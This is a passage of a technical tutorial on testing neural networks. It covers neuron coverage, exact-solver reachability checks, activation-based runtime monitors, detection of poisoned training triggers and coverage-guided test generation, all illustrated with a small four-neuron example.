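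For h3, the sum is x1 + x2 − 1.5. At test C, (0.5, 0.5), the sum is −0.5. Each step that raises both inputs by 0.1 increases the sum by 0.2. After three steps, the input is (0.8, 0.8) and the sum is 0.1, so h3 is active. A fourth step gives (0.9, 0.9), where h3 outputs 0.3.

For h4, the sum is −x1 − x2 − 0.5, so the program lowers both inputs. It stops at (0, 0), the edge of the input domain, where the sum is still −0.5. This shows that no input in the domain can activate h4, because the sum is linear and its maximum over the domain must be at a corner. The sum inside a neuron in a deeper layer can have many separate peaks, and the program may stop at one that isn't the highest, so a failed search there doesn't prove that the neuron can't be activated.

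### Searching with an exact solver

A solver can settle the question by finding the highest possible value of the sum. For neurons in the first hidden layer, this is a linear program, in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits on the inputs are linear:

```
maximise    x1 + x2 − 1.5
subject to  0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
```

The maximum is 0.5, at (1, 1), so h3 is reachable. The same program for h4 gives a maximum of −0.5, at (0, 0), so no input in the domain can activate h4. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls such a neuron "stably inactive".

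In deeper layers, the solver also has to represent the ReLUs that come before the neuron. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each ReLU a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If s is the ReLU's weighted sum, h is its output, and s always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are:

```
h ≥ 0        h ≤ U·z
h ≥ s        h ≤ s − L·(1 − z)
```

The constraints force h to equal s when z = 1 and zero when z = 0. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) used linear constraints in this way to determine which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs.

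Suppose the example had another hidden layer containing a neuron g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.2). Since h1 and h2 can each reach 1, a rough calculation gives an upper bound of 0.8 for the sum inside g. But h1 is active only when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only when x2 is larger than x1, so the solver considers the cases separately. If one of them is active, the sum is at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and if both are zero, it is −1.2. This proves that g is unreachable, which the rough calculation could not do.

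Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Solvers avoid checking most of these by computing bounds that rule out many cases at once. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Its experiments used a faster method called CROWN, which passes bounds from layer to layer, and this alone identified many neurons that were always active or always inactive. A tester could run a method like this first and use the exact solver only for the neurons it leaves undecided.

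### How large a network can a solver handle?

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) used mixed-integer programming to find the highest sideways speed that a network for motorway driving could suggest when another car was in the way. The solver took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network (4 × 10) and 3.7 hours for the 4 × 50 network. It ran out of time on the 4 × 60 network, but proved in about three hours that this network could never suggest more than 3 metres per second. A tester should likewise use the solver to check whether a neuron's sum can exceed zero, which may be much easier than finding its maximum.

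Solvers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes benchmarks with networks of up to 138 million weights. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. A tester can apply such a program to a hidden neuron by cutting the network off at that neuron and treating its weighted sum as the output.

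The size of these networks makes verification look more practical than it is, because many of the competition's questions concern tiny changes to a single image. For example, its two vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and the question is whether changing each pixel by at most 1/255 can change the answer. The benchmark's designers shrank the networks because transformers are so difficult to verify. Finding out whether any possible image can activate a neuron is harder, since the bounds become much looser over the whole input domain. Proofs over a whole domain seem most practical for small networks with few inputs, such as the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and about 13,000 weights, and they are far out of reach for a language model with billions of weights.

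A more modest search looks only near a known input. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepConcolic, a tool that picks an inactive neuron and looks for a small change to an existing image that would activate it. In the paper's example, a single clothing photograph activated 36.5% of a network's neurons. In under a minute, the tool made 100 attempts to activate others by altering individual pixels, which raised coverage to 56.9%.

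The tool's linear-programming version took up to 15 minutes to make ten attempts on the first layer, and the linear program grows with each further layer. Some attempts fail, but a failure only means that the tool found no suitable image near the one it started from.

### Four possible results

| Result of the search | What it means | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A realistic input | The neuron was merely untested | Work out the correct answer from the requirements and add the input as a test |
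| An unrealistic input | The neuron is reachable, but perhaps only because the declared domain is too broad | Exclude such inputs and search again |
| A proof that no input exists | The neuron is unreachable in the declared domain | Check whether inputs from outside the domain could occur |
| No answer in the time allowed | The cause is still unknown | Search for longer, or over a smaller domain |

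A search that runs out of time does not prove that no input can activate the neuron. When Ladner and colleagues score programs, they give 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, but they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer. They also run each counterexample through the network again, because a solver and the network may round numbers differently. A tester should do the same with any input the solver finds, especially if it activates the neuron only slightly.

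Deciding whether an input is realistic is harder. If the domain allows every pixel to take any value, most images look like static. Berthier and colleagues use two automatic checks. The first rejects a new input that differs too much from the input it came from. The second, which is optional, rejects a new input that is an outlier compared with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

Both checks can give the wrong answer. An image with one oddly bright pixel can pass the distance check although no working camera would produce it. The outlier check may reject a rare but genuine scene, which is what a tester hopes to find. When the inputs are measurements, their values may also have to be consistent with one another. Berthier and colleagues' other example uses 561 values that describe a phone's movements, and a search that changes a few of them independently could produce values for a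 movement nobody could make. Someone who knows the application still needs to look at the result.

In the four-neuron network, (0.9, 0.9) lies inside the domain. If nothing in the application prevents both inputs from being high together, h3 was never activated only because the test suite lacked such an input. Adding this input raises neuron coverage from 2 of 4 to 3 of 4. The output y is 0.6, so the network classifies the input as "positive", and the tester has to check this result against the requirements.

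No valid input can activate h4, the one remaining gap in coverage. But a faulty sensor might report (−1, −1), and then h4 and the output y would both be 1.5. That is higher than y for any valid input, and the network would answer "positive" because of the fault. The proof that h4 is unreachable therefore holds only if both inputs stay between 0 and 1.

### Switching the neuron off or forcing it on

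A neuron can be active without affecting the output, so researchers use ablation to test whether it does. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, ablation means setting the activations of chosen neurons to zero and leaving all the others unchanged. If the output changes, the chosen neurons contributed to it.

Ablating h3 on the tests that revealed the gap would change nothing, because h3 was already at zero in all of them. The tester needs to ablate it on the input that the search found, (0.9, 0.9). This lowers y from 0.6 to 0 and changes the answer to "not positive", so h3 alone is responsible for the positive answer on that input.

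If the search found nothing, the tester can force the neuron on. Setting h4 to 0.3 during test C raises y from 0 to 0.3 and changes the answer. Later parts of the network would therefore respond to h4 if it became active, but this does not show that h4 affects the answer for any valid input, since none can activate it.

Forcing can mislead even when the neuron is reachable. Setting h3 to 0.3 during test B, where h2 outputs 0.5, raises y from −0.5 to 0.1 and changes the answer to "positive". But h2 can be 0.5 while h3 is 0.3 only if x2 is 1.15, which is outside the domain, so no valid input could produce this combination of activations.

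### Finding out what the neuron responds to

Knowing what kind of input a never-activated neuron detects helps testers choose further tests or decide whether a requirement is missing. Cheng and colleagues proposed that safety certification include tracing individual neurons to the conditions that activate them, but they could only partly do this in their own case study.

Testers usually start by collecting the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and looking for what they have in common. These inputs can come from the training data or from gradient ascent, although images made by gradient ascent are often hard to recognise. Voita and colleagues used a stricter method for language models, calling a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time. The largest OPT model had 5,351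 such neurons, including one for forms of "weather" and another for forms of "school". If one of these neurons is inactive during testing, the tester knows which words to add to the test set.

Other neurons depended mostly on a token's position in the text, so a test suite of short prompts could leave some of them inactive no matter what topics it covered.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a single input contributed to the activation. For an image, the result is usually a map that highlights the most important pixels. The estimate often depends on a comparison input. The sum inside h3 rises by 0.8 between test C and (0.9, 0.9), and x1 and x2 each contribute half of the rise. If the tester compares (0.9, 0.9) with (0.9, 0.2) instead, x2 accounts for the whole rise, because x1 hasn't changed. The first comparison correctly suggests that h3 detects two high inputs, but the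 second would suggest that only x2 matters.

Many neurons have no single description, because a weighted sum can become positive in several ways. Networks may also need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. One neuron can respond to two things without causing much confusion if they seldom appear together. Voita and colleagues suggest that this shortage of neurons is why the later layers of language models, which deal with finer shades of meaning, can dedicate few neurons to single concepts.

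A neuron k = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.3) would show the problem in the example. It outputs 0.2 in both test A, where x1 is much higher than x2, and test B, where x2 is much higher than x1, even though the network gives opposite answers to these tests. Test A alone is enough to cover k, so neuron coverage would not show that test B was missing.

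## What does an unfamiliar activation pattern mean?

An input can also produce a surprising result by activating a neuron that stayed at zero throughout training, or by activating familiar neurons in a new combination. The network is then working outside the conditions in which it learned, so its answer may be unreliable. Several methods detect such inputs by recording the network's activations on the training data and comparing each new input's activations with that record. Testers can use these methods on a test suite, and operators can use them on a deployed system.

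### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed two scores for how far an input's activations are from those seen in training. Both treat the activations as a list of numbers, often from a single layer. For a classifier, they compare this list with the lists from training inputs that the network put in the same class. A dog photograph that the network labels as a cat can therefore score as surprising, even if the training data included many similar photographs of dogs.

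The likelihood-based score estimates how densely the training activations are packed around the new ones:

```
density(x) = average over the training inputs t of K(a(x) − a(t))
likelihood-based surprise = −log density(x)
```

Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x, and K is a bell-shaped curve that is highest when the two lists are identical. Suppose a layer has one neuron, which output 0.4 and 0.6 for two training inputs, and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. A new input that produces 0.5 has a density of 2.42 and a surprise of −0.88. One that produces 0.9 has a density of 0.022 and a surprise of 3.81.

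The distance-based score uses two distances between lists of activations:

```
dist_a = distance from x to the nearest training input with the same predicted class
dist_b = distance from that training input to the nearest one with another predicted class
distance-based surprise = dist_a / dist_b
```

We can treat A, B and C as the training data for the earlier four-neuron network. Of these, the network outputs "positive" only for A, whose hidden activations are (0.5, 0, 0, 0). The new input (0.9, 0.9) is also "positive" and produces (0, 0, 0.3, 0), so dist_a is √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58. The nearest training input to A with the other output is C, whose activations are all zero, so dist_b is 0.5. The surprise is 0.58 / 0.5 = 1.17. For (0.8, 0.2), which produces (0.6, 0, 0, 0), the surprise is only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

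Dividing by dist_b accounts for how close together the classes are. It also limits the score to classifiers, because a network that outputs a steering angle has no classes to compare. *FuzzInsight* (2026) describes a newer variant based on the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class's training activations vary little.

Researchers usually use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well such scores separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo tried to separate 9,000 ordinary test images from 9,000 adversarial ones. With distance-based surprise over all neurons, the AUC was 97% to 99% for five attacks on a digit classifier, but 72% to 93% for the same attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The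 networks were also less accurate on the more surprising ordinary images.

The result can depend heavily on which layer the tester chooses. For adversarial digits made with Carlini and Wagner's method, likelihood-based surprise had an AUC of over 99% in earlier layers but 38% in the last hidden layer, where many adversarial images were less surprising than ordinary ones. A tester who doesn't know what kind of unusual input to expect can't choose the best layer for detecting it.

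Adversarial examples also seem to be easier to detect than realistic corruptions, such as changes in contrast. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit classifier 100 times and tested both scores on both kinds of image. The distance-based score had an average AUC of 97% on adversarial images and 84% on corrupted ones, while the likelihood-based score averaged 92% and 78%. For adversarial images, the likelihood-based AUC ranged from 88% to 96% across networks that differed only in the randomness of training.

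Both studies measured how well the scores tell altered images from unaltered ones, not how well they predict mistakes.

The distance-based score is also slow to compute, because the program compares each new input with every training input. Weiss and colleagues found that comparing new inputs with only a random third of the training inputs lowered the AUC by less than 1%.

### Storing the patterns of each class

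A simpler method uses only which neurons are active. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training data through the trained network and, for each class, store the patterns that correctly classified images produce in one layer near the output. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, a program called a monitor compares the image's pattern with those stored for that class and gives a warning if none is close.

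A match is close if the two patterns differ in no more than a set number of neurons. In the example, the only pattern stored for "positive" is 1000, in which h1 alone is active. The input (0.9, 0.9) produces 0010, which differs in two neurons, so the monitor gives a warning if it allows one difference but not if it allows two. But if it allows two, it accepts 11 of the 16 conceivable patterns. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka therefore choose the number by trying several on labelled data not used in training.

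They tested the method on a digit classifier, monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. Their percentages imply the following counts for the standard 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Unfamiliar but correct | Unfamiliar and wrong | Familiar but wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 684 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 157 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 41 | 19 | 100 |

Requiring an exact match detects 69% of the mistakes, with false alarms on about 7% of the correctly classified images. Allowing two differences cuts the false alarms to 0.4%, but the monitor then detects only 16% of the mistakes. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka stress that nearly a third of the warnings at this setting point to a real mistake. A warning is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the classification is correct, since 100 of the 119 mistakes cause no warning.

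The traffic-sign monitor covered only stop signs and used the 21 neurons out of 84 that most influenced the answer. Requiring an exact match with a stored pattern was far too strict. The monitor gave warnings for 33% of the images, and the network had misclassified only a tenth of those. When patterns could differ in up to three neurons, the monitor gave warnings for 4.6% of the images, 55% of which the network had misclassified. Selecting neurons also keeps the monitor manageable, because the compact data structure that stores the patterns can handle only about 200 neurons.

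### Storing ranges of values

Activation patterns don't record how strongly each neuron responds. The input (1, 0) produces the same pattern as A, but h1 outputs 1, twice its highest value in training. A range monitor would detect this because it stores the lowest and highest output of each neuron, the same limits that boundary coverage uses.

Range checks miss unusual combinations of activations. If the training data had also included (1, 1), h3 would have a range of 0 to 0.5. The input (0.95, 0.6) makes h1 output 0.35 and h3 output 0.05. Both values would be within range, although no training input activated both neurons at once. A pattern monitor that required an exact match would give a warning.

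*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) combines the two ideas by dividing each neuron's outputs into several intervals and storing which one each output falls in. The robust version also accepts every pattern that a small disturbance of a training input could produce, which prevents false alarms close to the training data. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a drawback of using several bits per neuron is that the number of differing bits no longer has a clear physical meaning.

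Two evaluations from 2026 use softer versions of the range monitor, which count how many neurons are out of range. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) sets each neuron's range after leaving out its most extreme outputs, for example the lowest and highest 1%. An ordinary input then puts about 2% of the neurons out of range, or 40 out of 2,000, so *RangeAD* sets the alarm at 10%. On twelve tabular datasets, the untrimmed ranges gave the fewest false alarms, but their AUC was at most 76%, compared with nearly 80% for the trimmed ranges.

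Their method also separated ordinary photographs from pictures of space with an AUC of 96%, and street noises from gunshots with an AUC of 91%. But on the tabular data, it beat almost all the competing methods even before the networks had been trained. Training improved the results, but much of what the ranges detect must be that the data are unusual, which may have nothing to do with what the network has learned or where it will fail.

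*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of combinations by grouping each class's training examples into clusters and storing separate ranges for each cluster. An input's score is the number of values out of range for the cluster that fits it best. The version below averages this score over the possible classes, weighted by the network's probability for each. The unfamiliar images in the tests came from other datasets, some very different from the training images and others fairly similar. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

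| Training images | AUC, very different | False alarms | AUC, fairly similar | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 20.1% | 90.7% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7% | 42.2% | 80.0% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 94.8% | 22.5% | 83.6% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.1% | 22.4% | 78.6% | 66.2% |

These results are competitive with those of other current methods, but the false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. Even with very different images and the last network in the table, a tester would have to look through more than 2,200 false alarms to find nine or ten of the unfamiliar images. A higher threshold would reduce the workload but miss more of them.

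### Investigating a warning

During operation, a system may have to respond to an unfamiliar pattern before anyone can investigate it. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi. If the network is not meeting its requirements, separately certified monitoring software switches to another network that performs better in those conditions or, failing that, to a conventional backup with restricted functions. The monitor checks signals from the aircraft and its systems instead of neuron activations, but an activation warning could trigger the same kind of switch. The designers also have to prevent abrupt changes of control and repeated switching.

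The investigation can start with the input, because a fault there is often the easiest explanation to check. The tester looks for values outside the input domain, dead pixels, missing data, and differences in how the software prepared the input, such as colour channels in the wrong order. In the four-neuron example, the faulty sensor reading of (−1, −1) activates h4 and would set off a range monitor. A pattern monitor that allows two differences would miss it, because the pattern 0001 differs from the stored 1000 in only two neurons. Checking that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 would catch the fault whichever monitor is used, and the remedy would be to repair the sensor.

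If the input is sound, the tester compares it with its nearest training examples. Computing the distance-based surprise score already identifies the nearest example with the same predicted class, but the nearest example of any class is also worth checking. For (0.9, 0.9), the nearest "positive" example is A, at a distance of 0.58. C, which belongs to the other class, is closer, at 0.3, so the network's answer is doubtful.

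It also helps to see which neurons caused the warning. Here it is h3, which outputs 0.3 although it was never active in training. The ablation test showed that the positive answer depends entirely on h3. But if A, B and C were the only training data, training could not have adjusted h3's weight in y, because h3 contributed nothing to any of the training answers. The answer for (0.9, 0.9) would then depend on a weight still at its random starting value.

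None of this shows whether the answer is right. To check that, the tester needs the correct answer, which can come from the requirements, a person who labels the input, or an independent measurement. Suppose the requirements call for "positive" whenever both inputs exceed 0.6. Then the network is right about (0.9, 0.9), perhaps by luck, even though the activation pattern is unfamiliar. The tester can keep this input as a test, since a retrained network may get it wrong.

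A single warning may not mean much, so testers should also look for groups of similar ones. They can group flagged inputs by which neurons were out of range and by recorded conditions such as the camera, place and time of day. Fifty warnings from one camera suggest that it is faulty, but if they come from different cameras in snow, the training data may have contained too little snow. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that conditions have shifted since training and that the network may need an update. If there are too many flagged inputs to label, surprise scores can help testers choose which to label first.

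### Familiar but wrong

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors that check the declared operating conditions, monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that try to detect inputs the network will get wrong. They cite earlier work showing that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly or fail on a familiar one.

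The methods above can miss a mistake when the activations look familiar, because they compare activations with those from training and never use the correct answer for the new input. For example, the required output for (0.7, 0.7) is also "positive", but all four hidden neurons are zero, as they are for C, and the network outputs "not positive". The distance-based surprise is zero, the pattern matches a stored one, and every value is within range. No monitor of this layer could tell the two inputs apart, because their activations are identical.

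A mistake can also produce a familiar activation pattern when the training labels were wrong. If labellers marked many photographs of wolves as dogs, the network may learn to repeat the error. A pattern monitor would then store the activations for wolves as correct examples of dogs, since it relies on the same labels.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) tested methods for detecting mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the right and wrong answers come from the same kind of data. Existing methods had AUCs of about 50% to 55%, hardly better than guessing. The new method achieved 91% and 96% in two runs but only 50% in a third, which differed only in its random starting point. The experiment was small, and the digit monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka did much better than guessing on ordinary images, though it still missed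 between 37 and 100 of the 119 mistakes, depending on the setting.

Testers need labelled tests from both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In operation, they can also label a random sample of the inputs that caused no warning, to estimate how many mistakes the monitor misses. The warnings alone can't show this. If the network is wrong on 5 out of 1,000 sampled inputs, the monitor is probably missing about one mistake in every 200 unflagged inputs.

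### Hidden triggers

An attacker can create a familiar mistake on purpose by adding a mark to some training images and giving them all the same label. The network learns to link the mark to that label while also learning the real task. In an experiment by Usman and colleagues, the mark was a white square that made a network answer "7". The network performs normally on images without the mark, so an ordinary test suite is unlikely to reveal the hidden trigger.

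A monitor built from the poisoned data would probably accept the trigger, because the poisoned images are among its stored examples of a 7. Usman and colleagues did find that the white square pushed neurons outside their recorded ranges, but they probably recorded those ranges on clean images, since 600 images with the square would have widened them. A tester who wants a monitor to detect triggers should build it from data from a trusted source.

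If the tester has the poisoned training data, they can use the activations to help find the poisoned images. In activation clustering, the tester takes all the training images with one label, records their activations in the last hidden layer, and divides them into two clusters. The network classifies both real sevens and images with the square as sevens, but for different reasons, so their activations tend to form separate clusters. In this case, one cluster would contain about 6,000 real sevens and the other about 600 poisoned images. A class with no poisoned images can also split in two, for example into sevens with and without a crossbar, so someone has to look at the images in the smaller cluster.

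Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, works without the training data. It needs only the network and some clean images. For each class, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class:

```
patched image = (1 − m) × image + m × p
minimise (error in producing the target class) + λ × (sum of m)
```

For each pixel, m sets how much of the original the patch replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and p is the patch's colour. The setting λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. Making the network classify every digit as a 3 normally requires changing much of the image. But if the network has a hidden trigger for 7, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough to make it classify every digit as a 7.

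To decide whether a patch is suspiciously small, the method compares its size with the median for all classes:

```
anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)
```

Suppose the patch for 7 has size 10 and the patches for the other nine digits have sizes 60, 62, 64 and so on up to 76. The median size is 67 and the median distance from it is 5, so the index for 7 is 57 / 7.4 = 7.7. The usual limit is 2, and no other digit has an index above 1.3.

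The patch shows which answer the attacker wanted and roughly what the trigger looks like. The tester can add the patch to clean images and see which neurons respond much more strongly than they do without it. The trigger probably works through these neurons, and pruning them is one way to disable it.

A network may have learned a shortcut from clean data, such as a watermark that appears on most photographs of one class, so a small patch isn't proof of an attack. The method can also miss triggers that don't fit its assumptions. A trigger that covers much of the image would not stand out by its size, and one that works only on images of a certain class might not show up in a search for a patch that works on all classes.

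## When does adding tests help?

If a search finds a realistic input that activates an untested neuron, a tester can close the coverage gap by adding that input to the test suite. A large network may have thousands of gaps, so researchers have written programs that generate tests to close them. Someone also has to establish the correct output for each new input. Without it, the input can raise the coverage score, but the tester can't tell whether the network passed.

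### Three ways to generate tests

DeepXplore, the tool of Pei and colleagues, works on several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that they all put in the same class, c. It then picks one network to turn against the others, picks an inactive neuron, and changes the input in small gradient steps to maximise this total:

```
(sum of P(c) over the other networks) − λ1 × P(c) in the chosen network + λ2 × (value of the inactive neuron)
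```

P(c) is the probability a network gives to class c. The first two terms reward disagreement, the last rewards new coverage, and λ1 and λ2 set the balance. The program also restricts the changes, for example to different lighting or a small black rectangle, so that the image stays plausible.

Suppose a second network has the same h1 and h2 as the four-neuron example but outputs only h1 − h2. At (0.8, 0.6), both networks output 0.2 and classify the input as "positive". The program searches for an input that changes the second network's classification and activates h3. Here the outputs replace probabilities, h3's value is its weighted sum, λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 1. Raising x1 slightly leaves the total unchanged, but raising x2 increases it. At (0.8, 0.8), h3 is active and the first network still outputs 0.2, but the second outputs 0 and classifies the input as "not positive".

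Coverage-guided fuzzing needs only one network. Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the general method. The fuzzer starts with a pool of ordinary inputs called seeds. It alters a seed, runs the network on the result and measures coverage. If the altered input adds coverage, the fuzzer puts it in the pool and can alter it again. DeepHunter is one tool of this kind.

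The weakness of this method is that coverage doesn't increase when an input only gets closer to activating a new neuron. If the seeds are tests A, B and C, and a mutation can change each input by at most 0.2, the closest the program can get to activating h3 in one step is (0.7, 0.7). This is only 0.1 short, but it activates no new neuron, so the program discards it and never gets any closer.

Concolic testing avoids this problem by measuring how close each test comes. The name combines "concrete", for running the network on actual inputs, and "symbolic", for solving equations that describe its behaviour. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for neural networks with a tool called DeepConcolic. To activate an inactive neuron, the tool picks the test and neuron with the highest weighted sum, after scaling the sums to make layers comparable.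 In the example, it picks test C and h3, whose sum is −0.5. It then solves a linear program for the input nearest to C that activates h3. The solution is (0.75, 0.75), where the sum is zero, so a slightly larger input such as (0.76, 0.76) makes h3 output 0.02.

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the linear program keeps every neuron in earlier layers active or inactive, as it was for the chosen test. This avoids the many cases that slow down an exact solver, but the program can miss an input that would activate the neuron through a different pattern. If the program finds no input, the tool tries other combinations until it reaches a computation limit, then records a failure.

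### Where the expected answer comes from

DeepXplore uses agreement among networks as a substitute for the correct answer. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, calls this a pseudo-oracle (in testing, an "oracle" is the source of the expected answer). At (0.8, 0.8), the two networks disagree, so at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Under the earlier requirement of "positive" whenever both inputs exceed 0.6, the second network is wrong. At (0.7, 0.7), both networks incorrectly output "not positive". Shared mistakes like this are likely when networks are trained on the same data. Training several networks to compare them also becomes expensive when the networks are large.

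Another approach, metamorphic testing, alters an input in a way that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020) suggests that adding raindrops to a road image should not change the steering angle much. *DeepTest* (2018) applied the same rule to changes in weather, lighting and blur, and to small geometric changes. It limits the squared deviation to the network's mean squared error on the original images multiplied by a setting, λ. If that error is 4 and λ is 5, the squared deviation can be up to 20, so the angle can be off by about 4.5 degrees. With the same λ, a network with a mean squared error of 16 would be allowed almost 9 degrees, so the less accurate network gets an easier test.

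Metamorphic tests can also raise false alarms, because an alteration may change the correct answer. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and shifting a road image sideways may change how the car should steer. The tests can miss mistakes too. A network that steers the same wrong way on a dry road and in the rain will pass, because its answers are consistent.

DeepConcolic relies on a similar assumption. According to Berthier and colleagues, it accepts a new input only if it is within a set distance of the original, and reports an adversarial example if the network classifies the two differently. With a limit of 0.3, the tool would accept (0.76, 0.76), because neither value differs from C's by more than 0.26. The network classifies this input as "positive" and C as "not positive", so the tool would report an adversarial example, even though "positive" is correct under the requirements. With a limit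 of 0.1, the tool would reject the input and h3 would stay uncovered.

Human labels are independent of the network, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so Guo and colleagues devote part of their survey to choosing which inputs to label. People can also disagree about how to label an altered image, and some generated images have no correct label. Labellers therefore need to be able to reject images, or the suite will contain meaningless tests.

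Some requirements let testers recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. *Fuzzing the brain* tests networks that control electrical stimulation of nerve tissue, and looks for outputs that violate safety limits, which are failures whatever the ideal output would have been. An output within the limits may still be wrong.

Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) used realistic transformations to create new images for a trained driving network, and studied how they affected neuron coverage and the network's output. Recording both is useful because either can change without the other. Adding rain to an image might activate new neurons without affecting the steering, or it might change the steering angle by ten degrees without activating any neurons that the tests hadn't already covered. A tester who kept only the images that increased coverage would discard the second image, even though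 it reveals a problem.

### What happened when researchers raised coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested in 2020 whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They used eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons: four that recognise digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and two that steer a car. They took two adversarial attacks, Carlini and Wagner's method and PGD, and added a term that rewards coverage:

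```
minimise (the attack's own objective) + λ × (sum over layers of the distance from even activation)
```

The added term is smallest when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, so a larger λ pushes inactive neurons to activate. Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 suites by varying λ, the attack settings and the layers. Each suite contained 100 altered images, chosen evenly from all the classes. At a threshold of 0.2, neuron coverage was on average 17% higher, in relative terms, than for the unaltered images.

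They expected coverage to correlate with three qualities of a test suite. The first was the share of images that the network got wrong, which they treated as defects found. The second was how natural the images looked, which they measured with two standard scores for generated images. The Inception Score is high when each image clearly shows one kind of object and the set contains many kinds. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the altered images are from the originals, based on another network's activations. The third was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes, since a good suite should produce a variety of answers.

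They calculated 64 correlations for each quality, across different networks, attacks and thresholds, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Quality of the suite | Strong correlation in the expected direction | Any correlation in the opposite direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

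Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects found, more biased predictions and inputs that are less natural. The evidence for these claims varies in strength.

Most of the correlations for defects were weak. For seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average across networks was between −0.1 and 0.1, which suggests almost no relationship rather than a harmful one. The clearest sign of harm is that the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for coverage to 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000.

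The evidence on naturalness is stronger. FID got worse as coverage rose in 24 of 32 cases, so the paper's word "invariably" is too strong. In one pair of suites, the suite with 29% coverage had an FID of 0.10, while the one with 33% coverage had an FID of 2.96 and was visibly noisier.

The correlations do not support the claim about bias, since 39 of the 64 linked more coverage to a more even spread of predictions, as expected. The claim rests on a separate experiment with 300 digits, 30 of each kind, all of which the network had classified correctly. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered the images to raise neuron coverage by about 40%, and the network then classified 45% of them as an 8. Eights activate more neurons than most other digits, so making every digit look more like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. The paper reports an evenness of 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even.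 That figure can't be right, because the score would have been 0.30 even if all the other predictions had fallen into a single class. Still, 45% of predictions in one class is a serious bias.

They also generated suites with the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest. None of DeepXplore's correlations strongly supported any of the three expectations, and only one of DeepTest's did. Many of the driving images had turned completely white, but their expected answer was still the original scene's steering angle.

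### How a defender of coverage could reply

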